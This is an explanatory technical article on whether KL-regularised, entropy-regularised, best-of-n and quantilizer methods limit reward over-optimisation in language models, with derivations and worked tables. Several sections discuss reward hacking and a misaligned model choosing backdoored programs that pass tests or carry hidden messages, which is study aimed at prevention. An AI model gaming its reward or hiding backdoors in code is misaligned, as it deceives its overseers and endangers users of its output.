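# Does soft or entropy-regularised optimisation protect against reward over-optimisation?

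## What is soft optimisation, and what is it meant to prevent?

Reward over-optimisation is a failure of systems that maximise an imperfect measure of quality. The designers of a language model want helpful answers or faithful summaries, but no formula computes helpfulness, so they train a second model to score outputs and then adjust the language model to produce outputs that score well. The outputs improve at first, but if the adjustment goes on too long, they get worse while their scores keep rising. Soft optimisation is a family of methods that make higher-scoring outputs more likely without pushing for the highest possible score. A number called the temperature controls how strongly these methods favour high scores, and most of them also keep the language model close to what it was before the adjustment.

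The true reward, r*, is the quality the designers want, which training cannot measure directly. The proxy reward, r̂, is the score that training maximises instead. An exploit is an output with a high proxy reward but a low true reward. Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

### How a reward model learns, and why it errs

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people choosing between outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to Reddit posts. Paid labellers read a post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The reward model, a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then learned to predict the labellers' picks.

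Behind this training lies an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows. A person prefers output y₁ to output y₂ with probability

σ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of being chosen. Training fits the scores r̂ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser)). This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score on a given prompt doesn't change it.

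The reward model's scores are sometimes wrong, for several reasons. People disagree about which summaries are better. Stiennon's labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. The reward model also has limited capacity and is trained on few comparisons, drawn from a narrow range of summaries. Its scores partly reward length instead of quality. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Finally, the labellers' choices are an imperfect measure of what the designers want, and predicting those choices more accurately cannot correct for that.

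Stiennon and colleagues tested how much optimisation such a score can withstand by training several summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, at different optimisation strengths. Labellers then compared the results with summaries written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that labellers liked less. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later found the same rise and fall in quality, using a large reward model in place of human judges.

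Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, judged by the same measure. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the intended goal. Exploits range from long, confident answers that help nobody to repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

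The general principle is Goodhart's law, in its popular form the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy value also selects for lucky noise and gets less of the goal than the proxy predicted.
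- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when longer answers are better throughout the training data but worse once they run to several pages.
- Causal: an intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal, as when training lengthens answers although length went with quality only because informative answers tend to be long.
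- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the choice of metric so that selection on it serves those goals instead.

Not every form of over-optimisation makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward still rises with the proxy reward, but more slowly. They attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to the extremal form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur.

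### KL divergence, entropy and temperature

A soft method needs a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference distribution π_ref, usually the model before reward optimisation. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a concise one with probability 0.8 under π_ref and a padded one with probability 0.2. The reward model scores the padded answer 1 and the concise answer 0, but readers would prefer the concise one, so the padded answer is an exploit.

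Let π be the new policy, the distribution over answers that training adjusts. For each answer, the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) gives how many times likelier the answer is under the new policy than under the reference. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's own outputs:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that gives each answer half the time is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22 nats from the reference. A policy that always pads is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats away, and one identical to the reference is zero nats away.

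Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, without comparing it to another: H(π) = −Σ π(y)·ln π(y). The even split has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the 80/20 split has 0.50, and a policy that always gives the same answer has 0.

The temperature β sets the penalty, in points of reward, for each nat of distance from the reference. Moving from the reference to the even split raises the average proxy reward from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3 points, at a distance of 0.22 nats. The penalty for this move is 0.22 points at β = 1, which is less than the gain, but 0.45 points at β = 2, which is more. A high β therefore makes the optimisation soft, while a β near zero leaves departures from the reference almost unpenalised. Some papers use the inverse temperature, λ = 1/β.

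### The Gibbs distribution

Put together, these pieces give the standard objective. Training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r̂(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

the average proxy reward minus the price of departure. The best policy has an exact formula, and Rafailov and colleagues give a short derivation. Define the Gibbs distribution

π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

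r̂(y) = β·ln[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·ln Z.

Put this expression for r̂ into the objective. The terms in ln π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the only maximum is at π = π_β.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and π_β as the posterior. A one-point lead in proxy reward multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by exp(1/β). For the two answers above, this works out as follows.

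| Temperature β | Factor on the odds of padding | Probability of the padded answer | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 21.6% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 64.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

The Gibbs distribution approaches the reference as β grows without bound, because exp(r̂/β) tends to 1 for every answer. As β falls to zero, all the probability moves to the answer or answers with the highest proxy reward.

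Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse onto a single response to each prompt would happen even with a perfect reward function, if it were maximised without a penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the KL term both to keep the policy from collapsing and to keep its outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained. Varied outputs are evidence that the KL term has prevented collapse, but they do not show that the reward model's scores are still accurate.

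Entropy regularisation, common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, is KL regularisation with a uniform reference. If π_ref gives each of N outputs probability 1/N, then KL(π‖π_ref) = ln N − H(π), so the objective becomes E_π[r̂] + β·H(π) minus the constant β·ln N, and the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r̂/β). With any other reference, the KL term still rewards entropy, but it also rewards outputs that the reference makes likely. A uniform reference over strings of text gives gibberish and a careful answer the same probability, so only a difference in r̂ can make the optimal policy favour one over the other.

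### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling optimises the proxy reward without training. It draws n outputs from the reference model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. In the example with n = 4, the padded answer is returned if it appears in any of the four draws, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. Increasing n optimises harder, but the distance from the reference model grows slowly. The KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four draws and about 6 nats for a thousand.

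Best-of-n and the Gibbs distribution both reweight the reference in favour of high scores, but by different rules. When no two outputs tie, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the density ratio of best-of-n to the reference as n·Q^(n−1), where Q is the fraction of reference outputs that score no higher than a given output. This ratio depends only on the output's rank, and no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference. The Gibbs distribution depends on the size of the score, so a single output whose score is far too high can take nearly all the probability. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes best-of-n as an approximation to the mode of the Gibbs distribution, its single most probable output, rather than a way of sampling from it.

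*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the final choice with a lottery. The procedure again draws n outputs from the reference, but then picks output i with probability

exp(r̂(yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r̂(yⱼ)/β).

(That paper uses λ for the temperature, not its inverse.) As β falls to zero, the lottery becomes ordinary best-of-n. As β grows, it approaches picking uniformly at random among the draws, which is the same as a single draw from the reference. For a fixed β, more draws bring the result closer to the Gibbs distribution. In the example at β = 1, the padded answer is chosen 27% of the time with two draws and 33% with four, compared with 40.5% under the Gibbs distribution.

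### Three separate questions

Whether soft optimisation protects against over-optimisation depends on three things that are easy to run together.

The Gibbs distribution π_β is the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, but its derivation doesn't involve the true reward, so π_β can have a lower true reward than the reference. Suppose readers value the concise answer at 1 and the padded one at 0. The reference then earns an average true reward of 0.80, and the exact optimum at β = 1 earns 0.60.

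A training algorithm may not reach π_β. The derivation optimises over every possible distribution, but a neural network can represent only some of them, and training may stop far from the best of those. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between choosing a target that misses what people want and approximating the chosen target badly. Better approximation does not correct the target, so even a perfect sampler for π_β would produce the padded answer with the probability given by the formula.

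The temperature β is hard to set. Its effect depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes scaling the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs, then either holding β constant or varying it during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues, whose method trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, used different values within a single paper, with β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for Reddit summaries. Targeting a KL divergence instead still requires choosing a number, and the right one depends on where the true reward peaks, which can't be determined from the proxy scores.

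## Why would a softer optimiser be expected to do less harm?

A maximiser returns whichever output scores highest, so a single exploit can determine what it does every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples. A soft optimiser is meant to do better than a random pick while giving up only a limited, known amount of that safety.

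### Quantilizers and the cost bound

Jessica Taylor turned this idea into an exact rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the possible outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples one of them in proportion to its reference probability. With q = 1 it imitates the reference, and as q approaches zero it approaches the highest-scoring output that the reference can produce. To approximate q = 0.01, one can draw 1,000 outputs from the reference, score them, and return one of the best ten at random.

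MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer with a human reference as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A maximiser with the goal of reducing cancer might do so by increasing another fatal disease, if its proxy reward didn't count that as a harm. People rarely choose such a plan, so the quantilizer would rarely choose it either.

The guarantee has a short proof. Write Q for the quantilizer's distribution. Each output it keeps has probability π_ref(y)/q, apart from any output that straddles the cut-off, which gets less. Each output it discards has probability zero. So Q(y) is never more than π_ref(y)/q. Now let c(y) be the harm that output y does, where c can be any function that is never negative. Then

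E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ π_ref(y)·c(y)/q = E_ref[c]/q.

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference's, and this bound holds even if the designers don't know which outputs are harmful. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. Suppose the reference produces a disastrous output once in 100,000 draws, and the reward model gives those outputs its highest scores. A maximiser produces one every time, while the quantilizer produces one at most once in 1,000 draws. The protection disappears if exploits are common in the reference. If one reference output in 100 is an exploit, every output of this quantilizer could be one without violating the bound. In the earlier example, where the reference pads 20% of its answers and the reward model prefers padding, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 always pads.

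Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy reward. If a rule made some output more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, the bound would fail when all the harm was on that output. Every rule that satisfies the bound must therefore keep its density ratio to the reference at or below 1/q, and expected proxy reward is highest when the highest-scoring outputs are at that cap. Best-of-n has a cap of n instead of 1/q, so best-of-100 has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 but achieves no more expected proxy reward. A Gibbs distribution satisfies the bound with its own largest density ratio in place of 1/q, if that ratio is finite.

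The guarantee depends on choosing actions at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that some methods weigh the proxy reward against similarity to human behaviour but then choose a single action. If the possible actions form a continuum, each has negligible probability under the reference, so the chosen action could do unlimited hidden harm without affecting the reference's average harm.

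### From harm to true reward

The bound becomes a statement about true reward if c(y) is the size of the proxy's error, |r̂(y) − r*(y)|. Let k be the average size of that error over the reference's outputs. Under the quantilizer the average error is at most k/q, so

E_Q[r*] ≥ E_Q[r̂] − k/q.

Lowering q raises the first term and enlarges the second. For example, suppose proxy rewards under the reference are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k = 0.02.

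| Fraction kept, q | Average proxy reward | Largest possible average error, k/q | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.4 | 1.66 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 20 | −16.63 |

The guarantee is strongest near q = 0.05 and falls sharply as q shrinks further, because the average proxy reward grows slowly while the possible error grows in proportion to 1/q. These figures are lower bounds, so the true reward could keep rising as q falls well below 0.05 if the errors are not among the highest-scoring outputs.

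Large errors can hurt a quantilizer even if they cancel on average. Suppose half of the reference's outputs are worth 100 points more than their scores and half are worth 100 points less, so the net error is zero. If the overrated half scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and loses 100 points. Carey works out what designers can guarantee when they know only the net error. If the true reward never exceeds the proxy, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If the true reward can exceed the proxy without limit but fall short by only a fixed amount, either pure maximisation or pure imitation of the reference gives a better one. If errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee. According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

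Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In a driving task, the proxy rewarded a car for its distance to the right, although the goal was to finish quickly. In a hopping task, it rewarded leaning forward. In a pinball game, it rewarded the score but did not account for a trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the proxy gamed it in all three tasks. The quantilizers learned from the top-scoring human demonstrations and earned more true reward than these agents, but they did not consistently beat an imitator of all the demonstrations. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q did not improve on it by much. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied in theory. Carey notes that the trained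 networks only approximated a quantilizer, so they may perform worse than the theory predicts.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. A system that makes ten choices in a row, each with q = 0.5, can make a particular sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as the reference does. If the harms of separate choices add up, the total still rises by at most a factor of two. The larger factor matters when the harm comes from the combination, as when ten innocuous edits to a program together open a security hole. For a language model, it is safer to apply q to whole answers than to each word, and safer still to apply it to a whole course of action, although sampling and ranking whole plans takes much more computation.

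### Choosing q from measured error

According to *Embedded Agency*, adjusting the setting that controls a quantilizer's risk seems to improve performance while risk builds up, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes calculating the setting from the proxy's measured reliability.

In Gillen's scheme, the system learns a probability distribution over the true value of each possible policy, instead of a single score. Its designers then establish a generalisation bound, B, which limits the learned model's average loss on new cases from the reference distribution. The loss on a case is −ln of the probability density that the model assigned to the correct value, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Taylor's argument applies to loss plus C, where C is a constant large enough to keep the sum from going negative.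 The average of this sum is at most B + C under the reference distribution, and at most (B + C)/q under a policy with density ratios of at most 1/q.

Many possible true reward functions are consistent with the ceiling. Gillen's optimiser picks the distribution over policies with the highest average value under the worst of them. As the proxy becomes more reliable, the calculation permits harder optimisation. In Gillen's toy examples it gave values of q from 0.63 down to 0.02.

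If designers know the average absolute error k, the solution is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's loss, the solution sometimes also discards the highest-scoring policies, because their estimated values are too uncertain. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) explains that the best shape for the distribution depends on how quickly the proxy's accuracy is assumed to decline away from the reference. If it declines fast enough, removing the top of the distribution improves the guarantee.

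One reader of Gillen's post objected that almost any form of regularisation, including the KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality does not single out one method. Such a proof matters only if the errors it assumes resemble those that occur in practice. Gillen replied that the post identifies the right worst-case problem, and that the solution to that problem depends on a quantity designers can measure instead of guess.

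Another reader argued that the scheme limits but does not remove the damage from an imperfect proxy, and that designers will always be tempted to optimise slightly harder. Each step would do little extra damage, so they might notice the threshold only after crossing it. Gillen agreed about the temptation but thought that a calculated q would be harder to tamper with than one set by hand. Loose bounds would make the temptation worse, because a q derived from one would restrict the system far more than its proxy's accuracy required. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier whose estimated error is 1.8%.

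A more serious limitation, according to Gillen, is that people can supply training data only for outcomes they can evaluate. If labellers consistently overrate confident answers, a reward model that copies their mistake will pass a test on held-out labels, and the resulting q will be too small. Generalisation bounds also give little information about situations outside the training distribution.

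A soft optimiser might also not stay soft. An old objection to agents that aim only for a good-enough result is that building a maximiser is a good way to get one. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if its reference distribution made that step unlikely. But *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its own method when it modifies itself or builds a successor. Gillen accepts that quantilizers can fail this way and suggests adding a penalty on policies that gain unusual amounts of power, while a commenter on the post argues that some quantilizing agents can be stable.

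### Randomising among equally good answers

A different argument for softness applies even when the reward model ranks answers correctly. Many tasks have many correct solutions, and a misaligned model could choose among them to cause harm. When writing code, for example, it could pick a program that passes the tests but leaves an opening for a later attack or carries a hidden message. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this the exploitable search problem in its research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, and credits it to Pfau and Irving (2025). AISI is seeking a remedy called "unexploitable search", in which the model has to randomise among solutions that the reward doesn't distinguish between.

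Maximum-entropy training would do less harm if it reached its optimum. Suppose 1,000 programs earn the same top score and ten of them contain a backdoor. A maximiser can choose a backdoored program every time without losing any reward. The maximum-entropy optimum gives all 1,000 the same probability, so it chooses a backdoored program 1% of the time. A KL penalty has a similar effect, except that programs with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

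The protection is weaker if training stops short of the optimum. In this example, a policy that raises the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 10%, and otherwise keeps the optimal probabilities, is only 0.14 nats from the optimum. At β = 0.1 it scores about 0.014 points lower on the training objective, a difference a developer could easily overlook. A model can also gain entropy without becoming safer. For example, random variable names make programs more varied as text, but every program can still contain the same backdoor.

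With a KL penalty, the difficulty is choosing a good reference policy. A base model might be less capable than the people it imitates, or might itself be misaligned. A reference built from human continuations of the model's partial answers would penalise plans that no person would choose, but people would have to keep writing new continuations, and the penalty may limit the model to human ability.

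Pfau and Irving propose a game to target harmful choices more directly. One player secretly picks a test for some kind of bad answer, and the other then writes an answer. The writer loses if the answer fits the test and the opponent can produce a similarly high-scoring answer that does not. With unlimited computation, the writer's best strategy is to pick evenly at random from the top-scoring answers. If each bad answer has its own harmless counterpart that scores about as well, at least half of the writer's answers are then harmless. This guarantee is too weak for most uses. The game could also encourage harmful answers, because an opponent free to choose any test could choose one that harmless answers fit.

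AISI lists maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, KL-regularised reinforcement learning and games that reward diversity as methods to test for unexploitable search, under questions on which it knows of no earlier work. It also lists GFlowNets, networks trained to sample each solution with probability proportional to its reward. The argument for softness here therefore depends on how an exact optimum would behave and on trained models coming close enough to it, which is unproven.

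### Why not maximise a calibrated estimate?

Bayesian decision theory gives a reason to doubt that softness is ever the right aim. An agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true reward can calculate each output's expected true reward from the proxy score and everything else it knows. It should choose the output with the highest expected true reward, because a random choice earns an average over the outputs it might pick, which cannot exceed the best of them.

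Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise. An unusual answer scores 4 with noise of variance 9, and an ordinary answer scores 2 with noise of variance 1. The expected true reward is the score divided by one plus the noise variance, which is 0.4 for the unusual answer and 1.0 for the ordinary one. An optimiser that maximises these corrected estimates therefore picks the ordinary answer. Sampling from a Gibbs distribution over the raw scores, with β = 1 and a reference that gives the two answers equal probability, selects the unusual answer 88% of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.47. Applying the same softness to the corrected estimates raises this to 0.79, which is still less than the 1.0 from maximising them.

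The objection is correct for an agent with calibrated beliefs, and it means that softness is a remedy for miscalibration that makes results worse when the beliefs are good. The reply is that designers don't have calibrated beliefs about the outputs that matter most. Optimisation favours unusual outputs, for which there is little data and estimates depend heavily on prior assumptions. If the designers in the example wrongly assumed that the noise on unusual answers had variance 0.25, they would estimate the unusual answer at 3.2 and choose it every time. Their corrected estimate would be another proxy, and maximising it would select for its errors just as before. Modelling those errors would produce a further estimate with the same weakness.

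Applying a quantilizer to the corrected estimate requires much less knowledge. Its guarantee depends on k, a single average over the reference distribution. People can estimate k by sampling outputs from the reference and examining them closely, without having to know for which outputs the estimate is too high. Better calibration is compatible with softness because it reduces k, and a smaller k justifies a smaller q. The objection also assumes that the agent's goal is the true reward. A misaligned model choosing among equally good programs might be able to identify the ones that contain a backdoor, and calibration would not stop it from picking one.

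The reply depends on an accurate estimate of k. An error of 1,000 points on one output in 100,000 adds 0.01 to k, and a careful check of 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of missing it. At q = 0.01, the missed error could lower the average true reward by one point.

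## What happens to the true reward as the temperature falls?

Whether the true reward rises or falls as the temperature β drops depends only on the covariance between true and proxy reward among the current policy's outputs. The formulas are simplest in terms of the inverse temperature λ = 1/β, which is zero at the reference policy and grows as the temperature falls.

### Three identities

For a single prompt, the Gibbs distribution gives output y the probability π_ref(y)·exp(λ·r̂(y))/Z. As λ increases, the logarithm of the numerator grows at the rate r̂(y), and ln Z grows at the rate E[r̂], the average proxy reward under the current distribution. Therefore

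dπ_β(y)/dλ = π_β(y)·(r̂(y) − E[r̂]).

An output becomes likelier for as long as it scores above the current average, and less likely once the average has overtaken it. Multiplying both sides by any property g(y) and summing over outputs gives the rate at which the average of g changes:

dE[g]/dλ = E[g·r̂] − E[g]·E[r̂] = Cov(g, r̂).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They write β for the inverse temperature. Setting g to the proxy reward and then to the true reward gives the first two identities below. The third follows from ln(π_β/π_ref) = λ·r̂ − ln Z, which makes the KL divergence equal to λ·E[r̂] − ln Z. Its derivative is E[r̂] + λ·Var(r̂) − E[r̂], and the first and last terms cancel.

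- Proxy reward: dE[r̂]/dλ = Var(r̂)
- True reward: dE[r*]/dλ = Cov(r*, r̂)
- KL divergence: dKL/dλ = λ·Var(r̂)

Because a variance is never negative, neither the proxy reward nor the KL divergence falls as the temperature drops. The true reward rises while its covariance with the proxy reward is positive, and over-optimisation begins where that covariance turns negative. If the error is r̂ − r*, then Cov(r*, r̂) = Var(r̂) − Cov(error, r̂). The true reward therefore starts to fall when, among the current outputs, an extra point of proxy reward comes with more than one extra point of error on average.

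The variance and covariance are taken over the current distribution, not the reference, so a proxy that tracks quality well on the reference's outputs can still fail as the temperature falls. With many prompts, the relevant covariance is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A reward model might correlate well with quality across a dataset only because it gives higher scores to answers to easy questions. That correlation doesn't help the policy choose between two answers to the same question.

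Dividing the first identity by the third shows that each extra nat of KL divergence raises proxy reward by β points. The first steps away from the reference therefore need very little KL for each point of proxy reward gained. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper, gives the approximation KL ≈ ½·λ²·Var(r̂) for small λ, with the variance taken under the reference.

### An example with rare exploits

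Suppose that the reference model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt.

| Kind of answer | Probability under the reference | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 2 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 10 | −5 |

Among 9,999 of every 10,000 answers, the proxy ranks good answers above ordinary ones. The Gibbs distribution for this proxy changes with temperature as follows.

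| λ | β | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) | Probability of an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.138 | 0.010 | 0.07% |
| 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.48 | 0.174 | 0.071 | 0.64% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.166 | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.84 | 0.102 | 0.26 | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.35 | −0.588 | 1.35 | 17.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 6.12 | −2.675 | 4.77 | 57.3% |
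| 2 | 0.5 | 10.00 | −5.00 | 9.21 | 99.99% |

The true reward rises from about 0.10 to a peak of about 0.174 near λ = 0.43. It returns to its starting value just past λ = 0.6 and falls to about −2.7 at λ = 1.

The covariance explains why the true reward rises and then falls. Under the reference, the covariance is 0.175, and exploits are so rare that they subtract only 0.005 from what the other answers contribute. At λ = 0.43, the ordinary and good answers contribute 0.325 and the exploits subtract 0.318, leaving a covariance of about 0.007. As the temperature falls further, the exploits subtract more than the other answers contribute, and the covariance becomes negative.

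At the temperature that maximises true reward, exploits are about 64 times as likely as under the reference, while good answers are only about twice as likely. This is the point where lowering the temperature slightly further would add as much harm from exploits as benefit from good answers. The KL divergence there is only 0.07 nats, which would not look alarming.

Softening the optimisation slows the rise in the probability of exploits but never reverses it. In this example exploits have the highest score, so they score above the average at every temperature and their probability always rises with λ. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* makes the general point that lowering λ reduces how fast probability moves to bad cases, but cannot guarantee that the rate is zero or negative without information about which cases are bad.

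The proxy reward doesn't show the true reward falling either. Its variance rises from 0.37 at the reference to 1.24 at the best temperature and 20.7 at λ = 1, so the proxy climbs fastest while the true reward is collapsing.

### When do exploits take over?

A rough rule gives the temperature at which exploits come to dominate. It rests on the fact that a gap in proxy reward multiplies the reference odds by exp(gap/β), a relation that *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, uses to explain reward hacking. Let exploits have total reference probability ε, and let them score Δ points more than typical answers. Their odds against typical answers are then about ε·exp(Δ/β), which exceeds 1 when

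β < Δ / ln(1/ε).

In the example, Δ = 10 and ln(10,000) = 9.2, so the rule predicts that exploits take over at β ≈ 1.09. They actually reach half of all outputs at β ≈ 1.03, slightly lower than predicted, because good answers have also become more likely by then.

The takeover temperature depends on the rarity of exploits only through a logarithm, so making them much rarer gives limited protection. Making exploits 100 times rarer lowers the takeover temperature from 1.09 to 0.72, while halving their score advantage instead lowers it to 0.54. With the rarer exploits, the best achievable true reward rises from 0.174 to 0.38, still well short of the 1.0 that a policy giving only good answers would earn.

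The true reward starts to fall before the temperature reaches the value given by the rule, at which exploits become the majority. In the example, the true reward peaks at β ≈ 2.3, more than twice the takeover temperature. How much earlier the decline starts depends on how harmful the exploits are, which the rule leaves out. If each exploit had a true reward of −500 instead of −5, exploits would still take over at the same temperature, but the covariance would already be negative under the reference, so any optimisation would lower the true reward.

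The rule also doesn't cover exploits that score the same as correct answers, such as programs that merely fool an automatic test. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the share of these exploits among the accepted answers to a prompt is the same at every β, because answers with equal scores keep their reference odds. If the exploits in the example scored 2 instead of 10, they would make up one accepted answer in 1,000 at any temperature, and the true reward would rise towards 0.994 as β fell. But if half of the reference's accepted answers were exploits, half would still be exploits at any temperature.

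Best-of-n uses only the rank of each score, so the size of Δ doesn't affect it. In the same example, best-of-49 earns an average true reward of 0.96, because a good answer almost always appears among 49 draws and an exploit appears in only 0.5% of such batches. It makes exploits 49 times as likely as under the reference, slightly less than the increase at the best temperature, but it makes good answers ten times as likely, compared with twice as likely at the best temperature. Best-of-n also fails when n is too large, doing worse than the reference above roughly 1,600 draws.

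### Scores with no upper limit

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, carry out a similar analysis for a policy that chooses among a finite set of options (arms). They write the KL divergence and the true reward as explicit functions of λ, so varying λ traces the whole curve of true reward against KL. Their KL formula is the one derived above, but their printed formula for the true reward has a stray factor of λ, which would give every reference policy a true reward of zero. Without that factor, it is the weighted average used for the table.

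Zhu and colleagues then focus on the limit of large λ, where the policy always picks the arm with the highest score. This limit shows whether the final policy is bad, but not where the true reward began to decline or how much of it the policy had gained by then, both of which follow from the covariance identity.

Their explanation of why a learned score goes wrong implies that the takeover temperature can be infinite. Suppose three arms have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and a dataset compares the first arm with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third arm has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the training loss keeps falling as its score rises, so a reward model trained to the minimum would score it infinitely far above the first arm. An infinite Δ makes the takeover temperature infinite, so the Gibbs distribution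 always picks the worthless arm, whatever the value of β.

In practice, training stops before a reward model's scores diverge, and the model's architecture links the scores of similar answers, so Δ is finite. But its size depends partly on how long training lasted and how often each kind of answer appeared in the data. A β that was safe for one version of a reward model may therefore be too low for the next, even if both rank every answer identically.

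Zhu and colleagues propose changing the scores instead of the temperature. During training, their method gradually replaces the recorded choices with the reward model's own predictions, so options with few comparisons keep scores near their initial values. In a simulation with 60 comparisons, they varied λ and plotted true reward against KL. Ordinary training of the reward model led to over-optimisation, while the smoothed version approached the best possible reward. However, they used a single random seed, and the outcome depends heavily on which comparisons the sample contains. They attribute the problem to random variation in the choices, but acknowledge that systematic bias may contribute. Smoothing would not remove an exploit that labellers consistently prefer.

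### Other shapes of the curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four patterns: as the temperature falls, the true reward can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. In the earlier example of concise and padded answers, it declines from the start because the covariance is negative at every temperature, so the best λ is zero.

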